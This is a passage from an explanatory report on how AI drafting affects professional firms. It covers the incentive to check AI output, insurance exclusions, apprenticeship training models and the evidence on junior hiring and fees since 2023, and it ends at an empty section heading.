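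Insurance can weaken the incentive to check. Suppose the $50,000 loss in the invented example is the deductible on a $500,000 claim. If the policy excluded AI errors, the firm would pay the full $500,000. The check would save it $5,400 in expected losses and cost $3,000, so even the fixed-fee firm would have a reason to check. But a small firm with only $150,000 in assets could lose no more than that. The check would save it $1,620, less than the check costs, and the client would recover at most 30% of its loss.

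Some insurers have begun to write AI exclusions. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, also prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions matter less to a law or consulting firm.

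A professional indemnity policy usually covers claims that clients make during the policy year, even if the firm made the mistake earlier. A firm that accepts an AI exclusion in 2030 could therefore lose cover for a contract it drafted with AI in 2026. This matters most for work whose errors take years to surface, which Catalini and colleagues regard as the most expensive to verify.

An exclusion could also discourage firms from recording where AI text came from, because the insurer could use those records to refuse a claim. That would make it harder for reviewers to know what they were checking. An insurer could instead offer lower premiums to firms that keep cite-check records for all their work, whether or not they used AI.

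Avoiding AI altogether may also be risky. According to the law firm Steptoe, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in a July 2026 statement that a professional can be negligent for not using AI where a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have. The taskforce gives the example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider using AI to review a very large set of documents. The statement does not bind judges, but it gives firms another reason to use AI and check its output.

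### What clients can put in a contract

Clients could use their contracts to require firms to check AI drafts, but many are more concerned about price. Steptoe cites an Association of Corporate Counsel survey of 657 in-house lawyers, in which 59% reported no savings from their law firms' use of AI and 61% planned to press for changes in pricing and delivery. If a client negotiates a lower price without specifying which checks it covers, the firm can check less to protect its profit.

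Refusing to pay for review time is an especially risky way for a client to save money. In the invented example, the client would save $5,400 in fees, but if the firm then skipped the check, the client's expected loss would rise by $18,000.

Opinion 512 requires lawyers to disclose their AI use if a client asks, and sometimes without being asked, such as when the output will influence an important decision in the case. A client who learns that a firm used AI still does not know whether anyone opened the sources, so asking for the cite-check record, including who did each check, would be more useful. The checker's experience matters because, in the model by Huang and colleagues, paying weak checkers for visible effort barely helped them catch more errors.

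A refund clause makes the firm share the loss from an error, but the refund has to be large to justify a full check by itself. The fixed-fee firm in the invented example would have to risk refunding about $228,000, on top of its existing $50,000 loss, to break even on the full check. In Australia, Deloitte agreed to return only the last instalment of its fee.

Before Deloitte's errors became public, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had published model clauses for suppliers that use AI to provide a service, and British procurement guidance from February 2025 had suggested questions officials could ask bidders about AI. Officials can use these clauses and questions to find out whether a consultant plans to use AI, but somebody still has to check the report.

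Officials could do part of this themselves. If 10% of a report's references are false, looking up 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes each, that takes less than three and a half hours. If the contract let the government withhold the final payment until the report passed this test, the consultants would have a reason to look up the references first.

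## Economic models of training when AI does junior work

Fines, refund clauses and insurance discounts can give firms a financial reason to check AI drafts, but firms still need people who can find the errors. They have mostly trained these reviewers themselves, by having juniors spend years on routine drafting, much of which AI can now do. Economists have built several models of how this affects training. They agree that AI can undermine it but disagree about why firms would let that happen, and the reason determines which remedy would work.

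### The apprenticeship bargain

An associate who learns to spot a misread judgment can use that skill at any law firm. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms hesitate to pay for portable skills like this because a rival can hire the trained person and get the benefit. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) summarizes his answer, which was that trainees would pay for their own training, for example by accepting lower wages.

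Most trainees can't pay for training up front, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce. In Kellogg Insight, Rayo gives the example of an apprentice chef who, once fully trained, can open a restaurant and never repay the teacher. A lender can't repossess the chef's skill either. The *apprenticeship bargain* avoids this problem by having juniors do routine work for less than it earns the firm, in return for training. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, find that apprentices in such a bargain compensate the firm for their training both by accepting low wages and by working inefficiently hard.

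In an invented example, a junior's routine work earns a firm $240,000 a year. The firm pays the junior $150,000, what they could earn elsewhere, and uses senior staff time worth $70,000 to train them, leaving a profit of $20,000. After three years, the junior can bring in $400,000 a year at any firm and can demand about that much in pay, so the firm has to cover its training costs before then.

Now suppose an AI system can do the same routine work for $40,000. The junior's work is then worth no more than that to the firm, so the firm loses $180,000 a year on each junior, or $540,000 over three years. It would lose $30,000 a year even if the junior worked without pay.

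The training is still worthwhile overall, because it raises what the junior can produce by $250,000 a year, which would repay the $540,000 in just over two years. But nearly all of that gain goes to the junior, who cannot pay for the training in advance.

### Why seniors stretch training out

In Garicano and Rayo's 2013 model, a senior tries to earn as much as possible from a junior who has no money and can leave at any time. The senior controls how fast the junior learns and keeps everything the junior produces until training ends, after which the junior keeps it.

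A junior who quits earns what they can already produce. One who stays earns nothing until training ends, and then earns a graduate's full output. With *s* years of training left, the junior will stay only if

current output ≤ Y × e^(−rs)

Y is a graduate's yearly output, and r is the rate at which both people discount future income. If the senior taught everything on the first day, the junior would leave and the senior would get nothing. Longer training gives the senior more years of output, but the junior has to start from a lower level. Over T years of training, the senior receives

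T × Y × e^(−rT)

in today's money. The junior's output grows at rate r, which exactly cancels the discounting, so each year is worth as much as the first. The table uses a discount rate of 20%.

| Length of training | Junior's starting output, as a share of a graduate's | Value to senior, in years of a graduate's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 0.82 |
| 3 years | 55% | 1.65 |
| 5 years | 37% | 1.84 |
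| 8 years | 20% | 1.62 |

The best training length for the senior is 1 ÷ r years, where r is the discount rate, or five years here. Whatever the discount rate, the senior prefers the junior to start at 1/e of a graduate's output, or about 37%, and grow it 2.72 times (e, Euler's number) during training. At a discount rate of 10%, for example, training would take ten years but still start at 37%.

The model has no technical limit on how fast the junior can learn, so the training takes five years only to pay the senior. Garicano and Rayo regard this delay as a waste, and it is longer when the junior and the senior are more patient.

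### When AI raises the starting level

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to a model of this kind. AI can do every task below an *automation threshold*, so juniors have nothing to pay with until they know enough to outperform it. The latest version defines the *expertise leverage ratio* as

R = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

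The paper's central result is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if R is above e. The senior would have started the junior at 1/e of a graduate's output anyway, which is above AI's level. If R is below e, the junior has to start at a higher level than the senior would like. The senior then has less knowledge left to sell, and training gets shorter.

The next table applies the 2013 formula to this ratio, R, using invented outputs and a discount rate, r, of 20%. When R is below e (about 2.72), training lasts ln(R) ÷ r years. Each junior also costs the firm $300,000 to recruit and settle in.

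| Invented example | Before AI | R = 4 | R = 1.5 | R = 1.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate's yearly output | $400,000 | $600,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | n/a | $150,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Length of training | 5 years | 5 years | 2 years | 7 months |
| Value of the junior's output to the firm | $736,000 | $1.1 million | $608,000 | $236,000 |
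| After the $300,000 cost | $436,000 | $804,000 | $308,000 | −$64,000 |

At a ratio of 4, AI makes training more profitable because graduates produce more with it. At a ratio of 1.5, the firm earns less than before but still trains juniors. The firm stops training them when the novice who just outperforms AI produces about $385,000 a year, because the junior's remaining payments no longer cover the $300,000. A firm close to that point could stop hiring juniors altogether after one modest improvement in AI.

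The value e is therefore a guarantee rather than a tipping point, and training can even become more profitable when the ratio is below e. For example, if a graduate produced $1 million and the novice $500,000, the ratio would be 2 and the junior's output would be worth about $1.7 million to the firm.

Earlier versions of the paper divided the graduate's output by that of AI alone. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) still used that definition. The old and new definitions can put the ratio on opposite sides of e (about 2.72). Suppose a graduate produces $600,000, AI alone produces $150,000, and a novice only slightly better than AI produces $250,000 by using it as a tool. The old ratio is 4 and the new one is 2.4. Either ratio would be hard to measure in a professional firm.

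In the 2013 model, juniors still learn everything the senior knows when training is shorter, but that result depends on the senior being able to pass on knowledge at any speed. If a reviewer needs five years of practice to get good at finding errors, two years of training will produce a worse reviewer. In the model, the senior can also bring the junior up to the starting level immediately and for free. A real junior might need years to overtake a good AI system, and would produce little of value in that time. Rayo suggests in Kellogg Insight's article that universities could teach students enough to start above AI's level, which would move the cost of this early training from firms to students and governments.

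### Who learns from whom

A partner's corrections teach juniors some things that are hard to write down, which economists call *tacit knowledge*. In Ide (2026), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices pick it up by working beside experts. Ide cites a study by Emanuel et al. of a large company, where young engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

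People in Ide's model are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. A project has N routine tasks and machines can do I of them, so each expert who takes on a project hires N − I novices. Novices accept lower pay to work for better experts, and the best experts would have more applicants than places even if they paid nothing. Ide suggests this helps explain why McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants, though firms also use selection to find the most able people.

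When machines take over more of the routine tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. Those novices would gladly pay to keep their places, but they have no money and their labour is now worth less. They find work with weaker experts instead, learn less, and have less to teach the next generation. Long-run growth per period is

(N − I)^θ − 1

where θ is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

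One of Ide's examples uses N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5, with machines twice as productive as novices. Each active expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 2.7% a year if a period lasts ten years. If machines then take over another 0.3 of the tasks, output under Ide's equations jumps by roughly 36% before machine costs, but growth falls to about 1.7% a year. Within four decades, output is lower than it would have been without the extra automation. The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly is strong.

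The number of junior jobs does not change in this example, so counting entry-level jobs would not reveal the damage. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. To test the model, researchers would need to know who each junior works for.

AI could also increase the number of novices that the best experts train. If it saves them supervision time, they can run more projects. An expert who goes from one project with 1.7 novices to 1.25 projects with 1.4 novices each employs slightly more in total, 1.75. In a law firm, this depends on how long checking takes. A partner who spends as long on an AI draft as on a junior's gains no time for extra cases. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI is more consistent with top experts training fewer novices than with them training more.

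AI can also assist people who never learned from a good expert. Ide draws on joint work with Eduard Talamàs, which finds that AI that can't work alone helps the least knowledgeable people most. This help can offset some of the lost training, because an untrained associate with a good AI assistant may draft nearly as well as a trained one. But it can also make training less attractive. In Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), wages converge when AI is capable and plentiful but every task still needs a person, because deep knowledge then adds less. If a junior gives up $150,000 in pay to train and graduates earn $250,000 a year more than untrained workers, the junior recovers the lost pay within eight months. If AI assistance cuts that difference to $30,000, recovering it takes five years.

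AI probably makes up for a lack of training less well in checking than in drafting. An AI assistant can write a paragraph that an untrained associate couldn't have written, but the associate still has no independent way to tell when the paragraph is wrong.

### The missing junior loop

In Garicano and Rayo's model, AI takes away the work that juniors use to pay for their training. Catalini and colleagues worry that it also takes away the training itself. They treat experience as a stock that people build through education and practice and lose without them. In simplified form:

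change in experience = practice + education + simulated practice − decay

In the missing junior loop, the practice term shrinks, and fewer people become able to check AI output even as the amount to check grows. This is harder to fix with money than the first problem. A government could pay firms to keep hiring juniors, but juniors who spend their days forwarding AI drafts would not become reviewers.

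The shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 capable reviewers, and each year 4% of them retire and are replaced by 40 juniors who have finished eight years of training. If firms halve their intake today, the number of reviewers stays at 1,000 for eight years, because juniors already in training continue to replace those who retire. It then falls to about 830 over the next ten years and about 720 over the ten after that. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before it existed. If so, a firm's good results with its current partners are weak evidence of how well its review will work in 2045.

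Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. For example, a senior associate's corrections to an AI draft may improve the software instead of teaching a junior.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) combines these ideas in a model of a firm with juniors and seniors. AI first takes over well-documented tasks, which were mostly the juniors' work, so the firm needs fewer juniors. In every version of the model where junior numbers reach a low point, that point comes in 2027. AI then takes over some of the seniors' tasks, and the firm hands these to juniors who use AI and cost a third as much as seniors. Juniors' share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035.

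Those juniors may not become seniors, because in Catrinescu's model people develop senior judgement only on work that AI can't do, and there is less of that work each year. The firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of seniors. The shortage affects 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates are weak forecasts because they depend on an assumed adoption curve and a guess about how fast AI absorbs tacit knowledge. The model is more useful for showing that a recovery in junior hiring would not prove that training had recovered. Catrinescu proposes that firms give juniors some of the work AI can't do and make them answerable for it. For example, a law firm might let an associate choose the arguments for a small motion before seeing any AI draft.

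### Hiring reviewers that other firms trained

A firm can also avoid the cost of training by hiring reviewers from its rivals. In the invented example, AI made each junior cost the firm $540,000 over three years. Suppose a trained reviewer then prevents $900,000 of losses over a career, in addition to earning their pay, at whichever firm employs them. Training that reviewer leaves the firms $360,000 better off together. But if ten similar firms are equally likely to end up with the reviewer, the firm that pays for the training can expect only $90,000 of the benefit, so it does better to train nobody and hope to hire a reviewer trained elsewhere.

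Once AI does juniors' routine work for less, a firm would have to keep about 60% of its trainees for their whole careers to break even on training them. Maister's model consulting firm keeps only about 40%. Such a firm could afford to lose most of its juniors only while their routine work paid for their training.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this free-rider problem across an economy. In the model, workers learn by doing tasks and later become managers, who use AI to create new tasks. Each firm is too small to consider how its automation affects the skills of the whole industry, and a junior can't change a firm's decision to automate by offering to take a pay cut.

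In a model by Afrouzi and colleagues, the economy can settle into either of two states if learning on the job matters enough. In one, firms automate less, juniors learn a lot, and cheaper AI helps because skilled managers use it to create more work for juniors to learn from. In the other, which they call a "human-capital trap", firms automate heavily and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Firms' profits are about the same in both states, and workers bear most of the loss, so firms have little reason to escape the trap, even by acting together.

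Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing the creation of new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage the creation of new tasks. In Garicano and Rayo's model, by contrast, training depends only on whether one senior and one junior both gain from it, so a loan or grant to the junior could be enough.

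Silicon Continent mentions Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training that develops judgement. In the invented example, the refund would cut the firm's yearly loss on a junior from $180,000 to $45,000, still too much for a firm that expects to lose the junior to a rival. Silicon Continent also suggests that competitors could share training costs through an industry group. This would address free-riding more directly, as long as most firms joined. Juniors could agree to work for less after training, but firms would need a way to enforce that agreement on those who leave.

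Demertzis (2026) proposes that firms measure "expertise created per year" as well as output per employee. A law firm could do this by planting errors in old briefs and counting how many more of its associates can find them each year. If clients asked for the result before hiring a firm, training would bring in business and the firm would keep more of the benefit.

Training too few juniors now would leave firms with too few capable reviewers later, and those reviewers could charge more. In the formula from Catalini and colleagues, that would raise the cost to verify, so more drafts would cost more to check than a firm will pay. The partners who cut training today may have retired by then, and clients would bear much of the cost.

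### Why the shortage may not happen, or may not matter

AI may also help train juniors. Garicano's slides cite a study of customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34% and helped them learn faster. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time people need to master a skill. A junior reviewing real drafts might see a few serious errors a month and wait years to learn about one in a contract, whereas a simulation could present 20 in an afternoon and give the answers immediately. If simulation cut the training in the invented example from three years to one at the same yearly cost, the firm's loss would fall from $540,000 to $180,000. Experiments would need to test whether the skill carries over to real drafts.

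Expertise could also become valuable enough to cover the cost of training, as it does when Garicano and Rayo's ratio is high. Autor and Thompson (2026) warn in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI could make a few people's expertise more valuable and many others' less valuable, though it could also open up occupations that used to be exclusive. If only a few graduates gain the more valuable expertise, a larger reward at the top may still not persuade many juniors to accept years of low pay.

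Later AI systems may also need much less human checking. In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano says that human time is the bottleneck as long as AI makes many mistakes, and he expects a sudden jump once an AI lawyer can work alone. In his model of plentiful AI that works alone, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, while those who know more handle the problems it can't solve. Such an economy needs fewer reviewers, but each is harder to train because they must know more than a much better AI system.

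Radiology shows how hard the timing is to predict. Garicano recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. By 2025, demand for radiologists and their pay had both reached record highs, because images vary in practice and legal liability keeps a person involved. Court rules that hold the signing lawyer responsible have a similar effect on legal work. But AI has improved quickly enough that firms can't assume they will need as many reviewers in ten years as they do now.

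Training takes years, so firms have to decide whether to train reviewers before they know how much checking later AI systems will need. With the invented figures, training a reviewer costs $540,000 and saves the ten firms $900,000 between them if AI drafts still need checking. The firms should jointly pay for the training if they think there is more than a 60% chance that drafts will still need checking. A firm deciding alone expects at most $90,000 of the savings, so it won't train anyone even if it is certain that drafts will need checking.

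## Records and surveys of fees and junior hiring since 2023

If firms are training fewer reviewers, junior hiring should fall first. Since late 2022, employers in several countries have hired fewer young people for jobs where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, and most of their data cover whole economies, in which law firm associates and audit juniors are a small group. Fees seem to have changed much less than hiring.

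### American payrolls

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the ADP clients that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do.

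Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Exposed jobs therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with other jobs. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

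This gap comes from hiring, which fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and not from firms dismissing young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both groups, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. Juniors who already have a job are mostly keeping it, so the people missing out on training are those who were never hired.

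Besides AI, possible causes include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and changes in hiring brought by the boom in remote work. To test these explanations, the researchers compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −4.8 points |
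| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −6.2 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −6.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −4.5 |
| All three | −8.0 | −4.4 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap among the youngest workers, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for working from home makes only a small difference. This adjustment is also a partial test of offshoring, because jobs that can be done from home are easier to move abroad.

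Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. In a wider sample, which includes firms that joined the data as late as 2021, the education adjustment removes about 70% of the gap. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI mostly affects work that graduates do, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence against the explanation that graduates had a bad few years. Nearly everyone who drafts or reviews for a professional firm has a degree, so the adjusted figures of 8 or 9 points are probably a better guide to these firms than the 19%.

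The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in exposed jobs had risen relative to other jobs during the pandemic and then fallen, although by November 2022 it was roughly back where it had started. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample includes few firms with under ten employees and overrepresents people in exposed occupations.

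How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users hand over a task completely or get help while doing it themselves. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where they mostly get help, it did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 tended to rise. A law firm could use AI either way, to write the first draft or to highlight passages for a junior who writes the draft.

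### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure describes an occupation, so it doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied employers directly, using LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

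Their basic comparison is

effect = change in junior jobs at adopters − change in junior jobs at other firms

Junior employment at adopters and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. In early 2023 it began to fall behind at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

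Adopters might have had other problems, such as losing a large customer, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm in the same quarter. They again found a drop of roughly 9%. This comparison removes any shock that affects both ranks equally, but weak demand often affects juniors more, because cancelling next year's recruitment is easier than dismissing experienced staff. The researchers partly addressed this by allowing each industry's juniors and seniors to follow separate trends. They also found no evidence that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Offshoring is harder to exclude, because a firm reorganizing its work around AI may also be moving some of it abroad.

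The definition of an adopter misses firms whose staff use AI without an official project. A partner at Butler Snow used ChatGPT privately, for example, which would not by itself have made the firm an adopter. Such errors put some firms that use AI in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

Junior jobs began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, which is very fast for a new technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks soon, though they cannot test this with their data. If those firms expected too much of AI, hiring may recover, but they will have hired fewer of the juniors who would later have become reviewers.

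Job advertisements give some idea of what the remaining juniors do. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for juniors after 2023, and tasks that had mostly belonged to seniors did not take their place. In Catrinescu's model, juniors with AI eventually take over some of the seniors' work, but there was little sign of this by 2025. Promotions at these firms became slightly more frequent.

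Graduates of mid-ranking universities had larger losses than those from the most and least prestigious ones. Leading law and consulting firms recruit heavily from the top universities, so their intake may have fallen less than average. The harm in Ide's model could still occur, because in that model strong graduates still find jobs but learn from weaker mentors.

### Hiring and headcount in France and Sweden

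French data show how hiring can fall while headcount hardly changes. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms.

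Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) says the study covers more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, reports a 28% fall in hires in the most vulnerable occupations and calls the 75,000 lost contracts stolen jobs. That goes too far, because a firm can sign fewer new contracts and still employ as many people as before if fewer leave.

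For training, though, hires matter more than headcount. A firm with 100 juniors might normally hire 30 a year and lose 30. If hiring falls by 28%, to about 22, and departures also fall to 22, the firm still has 100 juniors. Each gets more practice because they stay about four and a half years instead of just over three. But the firm trains 80 fewer people over ten years, a drop that can't be seen from headcount alone.

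Swedish researchers used official registers of the entire workforce up to June 2025 and compared occupations within the same employer, so an employer's general difficulties should not affect the result. According to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5% compared with less exposed ones. The researchers attributed the overall drop in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

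### Why Canada's results look different

A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

This conflicts less with the American and Swedish results than it seems to. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 20% in jobs with little exposure to AI and by 25% in highly exposed jobs. An economist who asks why youth hiring fell will correctly answer that most of the decline had nothing to do with AI, since hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure. Another who asks whether exposed jobs did worse will also be right to report a gap of 5 percentage points.

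A national survey could also easily miss a fall in junior employment at AI adopters, because they account for a small share of jobs. The adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study made up 3.7% of firms and had about 16% of the jobs. If they also employed 16% of juniors, and other firms did not change their hiring, a 9% fall at adopters would reduce total junior employment by only about 1.4%.

Other Canadian work is consistent with AI having a modest effect on top of a weak job market. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*,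 a report on Canada's youth labour market, attributes part of the decline to the slowing economy. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while workers in those occupations continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rates as workers elsewhere. It measured this change from 2019, so some of it may have happened before ChatGPT existed.

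Catrinescu notes that the European Central Bank attributes the euro area's weak youth employment to the economic cycle, and that the OECD thinks language models have played a limited role.

Firms' own explanations for job cuts are less reliable than any of these comparisons. Catrinescu's collection of labour market figures cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that tracks announced job cuts, in which employers blamed AI for 116,175 of the 529,914 cuts announced between January and August 2026, or 22%. But the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) warns that companies sometimes use AI as cover for redundancies with other causes. Investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about falling sales. The announcements also cover people who already have jobs, while the payroll studies find the change mostly in hiring.

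### Juniors in law, consulting and accounting

The age groups in the payroll data match entry-level jobs more closely in some professions than in others. Many consulting analysts and audit juniors start work at 22 or 23. American law graduates are usually 25 or older, so most first-year associates are in the 26-to-30 group or about to join it. The gap in that group was about 5 points and could be due to chance. Employers may be cutting back on analysts before associates, or lawyers' much longer training before they start work may protect them. Paralegals often start younger, and they do many of the cite-checks.

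Delacroix lists consulting among the most affected sectors in France, along with communications, marketing and programming, but does not include law or accounting. The list comes from a short news article, which gives no separate figure for consulting.

Job advertisements suggest that employers in general want fewer entry-level workers relative to senior ones. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that entry-level advertisements in the United States fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose 14.7%. The number of entry-level advertisements per senior one therefore fell by 19%. Workers with more than ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs. A firm that can hire them has less reason to train graduates, which is another example of the free-rider problem.

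Hiring plans can also change quickly. Employers surveyed by NACE, an American association for graduate recruitment, first expected to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous class. By spring, employers expected a 5.6% increase.

A cut as large as the one at AI adopters would have a noticeable but moderate effect on a professional firm's economics. If the invented law firm had 9% fewer associates and the same number of partners, its leverage would fall from 4 to about 3.6. Under hourly billing, with nothing else changed, each partner would lose roughly $180,000 of the $3 million profit. Partners who bill by the hour therefore have a good reason to keep their juniors busy, while partners on fixed fees have the opposite incentive.

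Leverage can also stay the same while the review chain changes. If a firm replaces two first-year associates with two experienced ones, it will probably check drafts better for several years, because more of its staff can spot a misstated holding. The problem comes later, when the experienced associates leave and nobody has been learning to replace them. Published headcounts that combine all ranks below partner would not show this change in staffing. Employee payrolls are little help either, because they usually omit equity partners, who take a share of the profits instead of a salary.

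A researcher could compare a firm's graduate intake with its workload to distinguish the effect of AI on hiring from that of weak demand. If fee income and the number of cases grow while the intake shrinks, lack of work is an unlikely explanation. If the intake shrinks in London or New York but grows in the firm's offices in cheaper countries, offshoring is a better explanation. AI can also make offshoring easier, since a small team abroad may be able to edit drafts that it could not have written, so it will not always be possible to separate the two causes.

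### What firms charge

About 90% of legal spending still goes through standard hourly arrangements, according to an estimate based on Thomson Reuters data, and the data show no general move to fixed fees in the first years of generative AI. But fixed fees could have become common for small, routine work, where AI drafting is easiest, without much effect on total spending. For example, if a client paid for 50 cases by the hour at $90,000 each and 50 at a fixed fee of $10,000 each, hourly billing would account for 90% of the spending but only half of the cases.

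Rates have not fallen either. Thomson Reuters measured 7.4% growth in the first half of 2025. A firm that raised its rates by that much could work 6.9% fewer hours and still send the same bill. To find out whether AI has cut the time spent on each case, clients would need to compare hours for similar cases over several years.

Changing how a firm charges may also matter less than it seems. A firm can set a fixed fee by estimating the hours and multiplying by its usual rates, then judge its staff by whether they stay within the estimate. The staff then work under something like an auditor's time budget, even though the invoice shows a single price. A firm built around AI from the start has few hours to sell, so it has more reason to charge a fixed or outcome-based fee. Whether it pays for checking depends on the same calculation as in any other fixed-fee firm.

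Most of the organizations that publish these numbers have something to gain from them. Thomson Reuters sells legal research and AI tools to law firms. Clio, whose survey found that most solo practitioners and mid-sized firms had adopted AI, sells them practice management software. High adoption figures can make lawyers who haven't bought anything feel behind. The Association of Corporate Counsel represents clients, who can argue more strongly for discounts if most of them report no savings from their law firms' use of AI. These interests don't make the figures false, but billing records are harder to distort than opinions. The hourly share and the growth in rates therefore deserve more trust than the adoption figures, especially as "adoption" can mean anything from one experiment to daily use.

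### What professionals say about checking

A more basic problem with surveys that ask professionals whether they check AI output is that an honest answer can be wrong. In the Lacey case, each firm relied on the other, so either could sincerely have said that weekend that the brief's citations were being checked. The associate and partner at K&L Gates could not have answered a question about checking AI text, because they did not know the brief contained any.

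A survey answer worded "I always verify" can also cover different habits. A lawyer who only looks up each citation might tick it, and so might one who also reads each decision, but only the second would catch a misstated holding. Someone who checks 95% of their AI drafts might tick it too, and if they produce 200 a year, ten go out unchecked.

People may also see other people's lapses more clearly than their own. In Nehme and colleagues' survey of British auditors, experienced staff tended to blame juniors for unfinished work. But at Butler Snow, the false citations came from a partner. If a firm surveys only partners, the results could make partners' own work, which gets the least review, look better than it is.

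The way lawyers charge can also bias their records of how long review takes. Opinion 512 lets lawyers on hourly rates bill for checking but not for the hours that AI saved, which gives them some temptation to overstate the time they spend checking. Lawyers on a fixed fee earn nothing extra by recording that time and may not bother. Time sheets could then show more checking under hourly billing even if lawyers did the same amount under both. If clients refuse to pay for review, the records can instead understate it, because lawyers may stop recording hours they don't expect to be paid for, as many of North Carolina's assigned counsel did.

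Firms could get better figures from legal database logs than from a questionnaire. The databases can log which decisions a lawyer opened and for how long, so a firm could take a random sample of its filed briefs and check what share of the cited cases anyone on the team had opened before filing. If nobody opened a case, probably nobody read it, though some of the opened cases may also have gone unread.

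## Studies of whether relying on AI weakens the skill to check it

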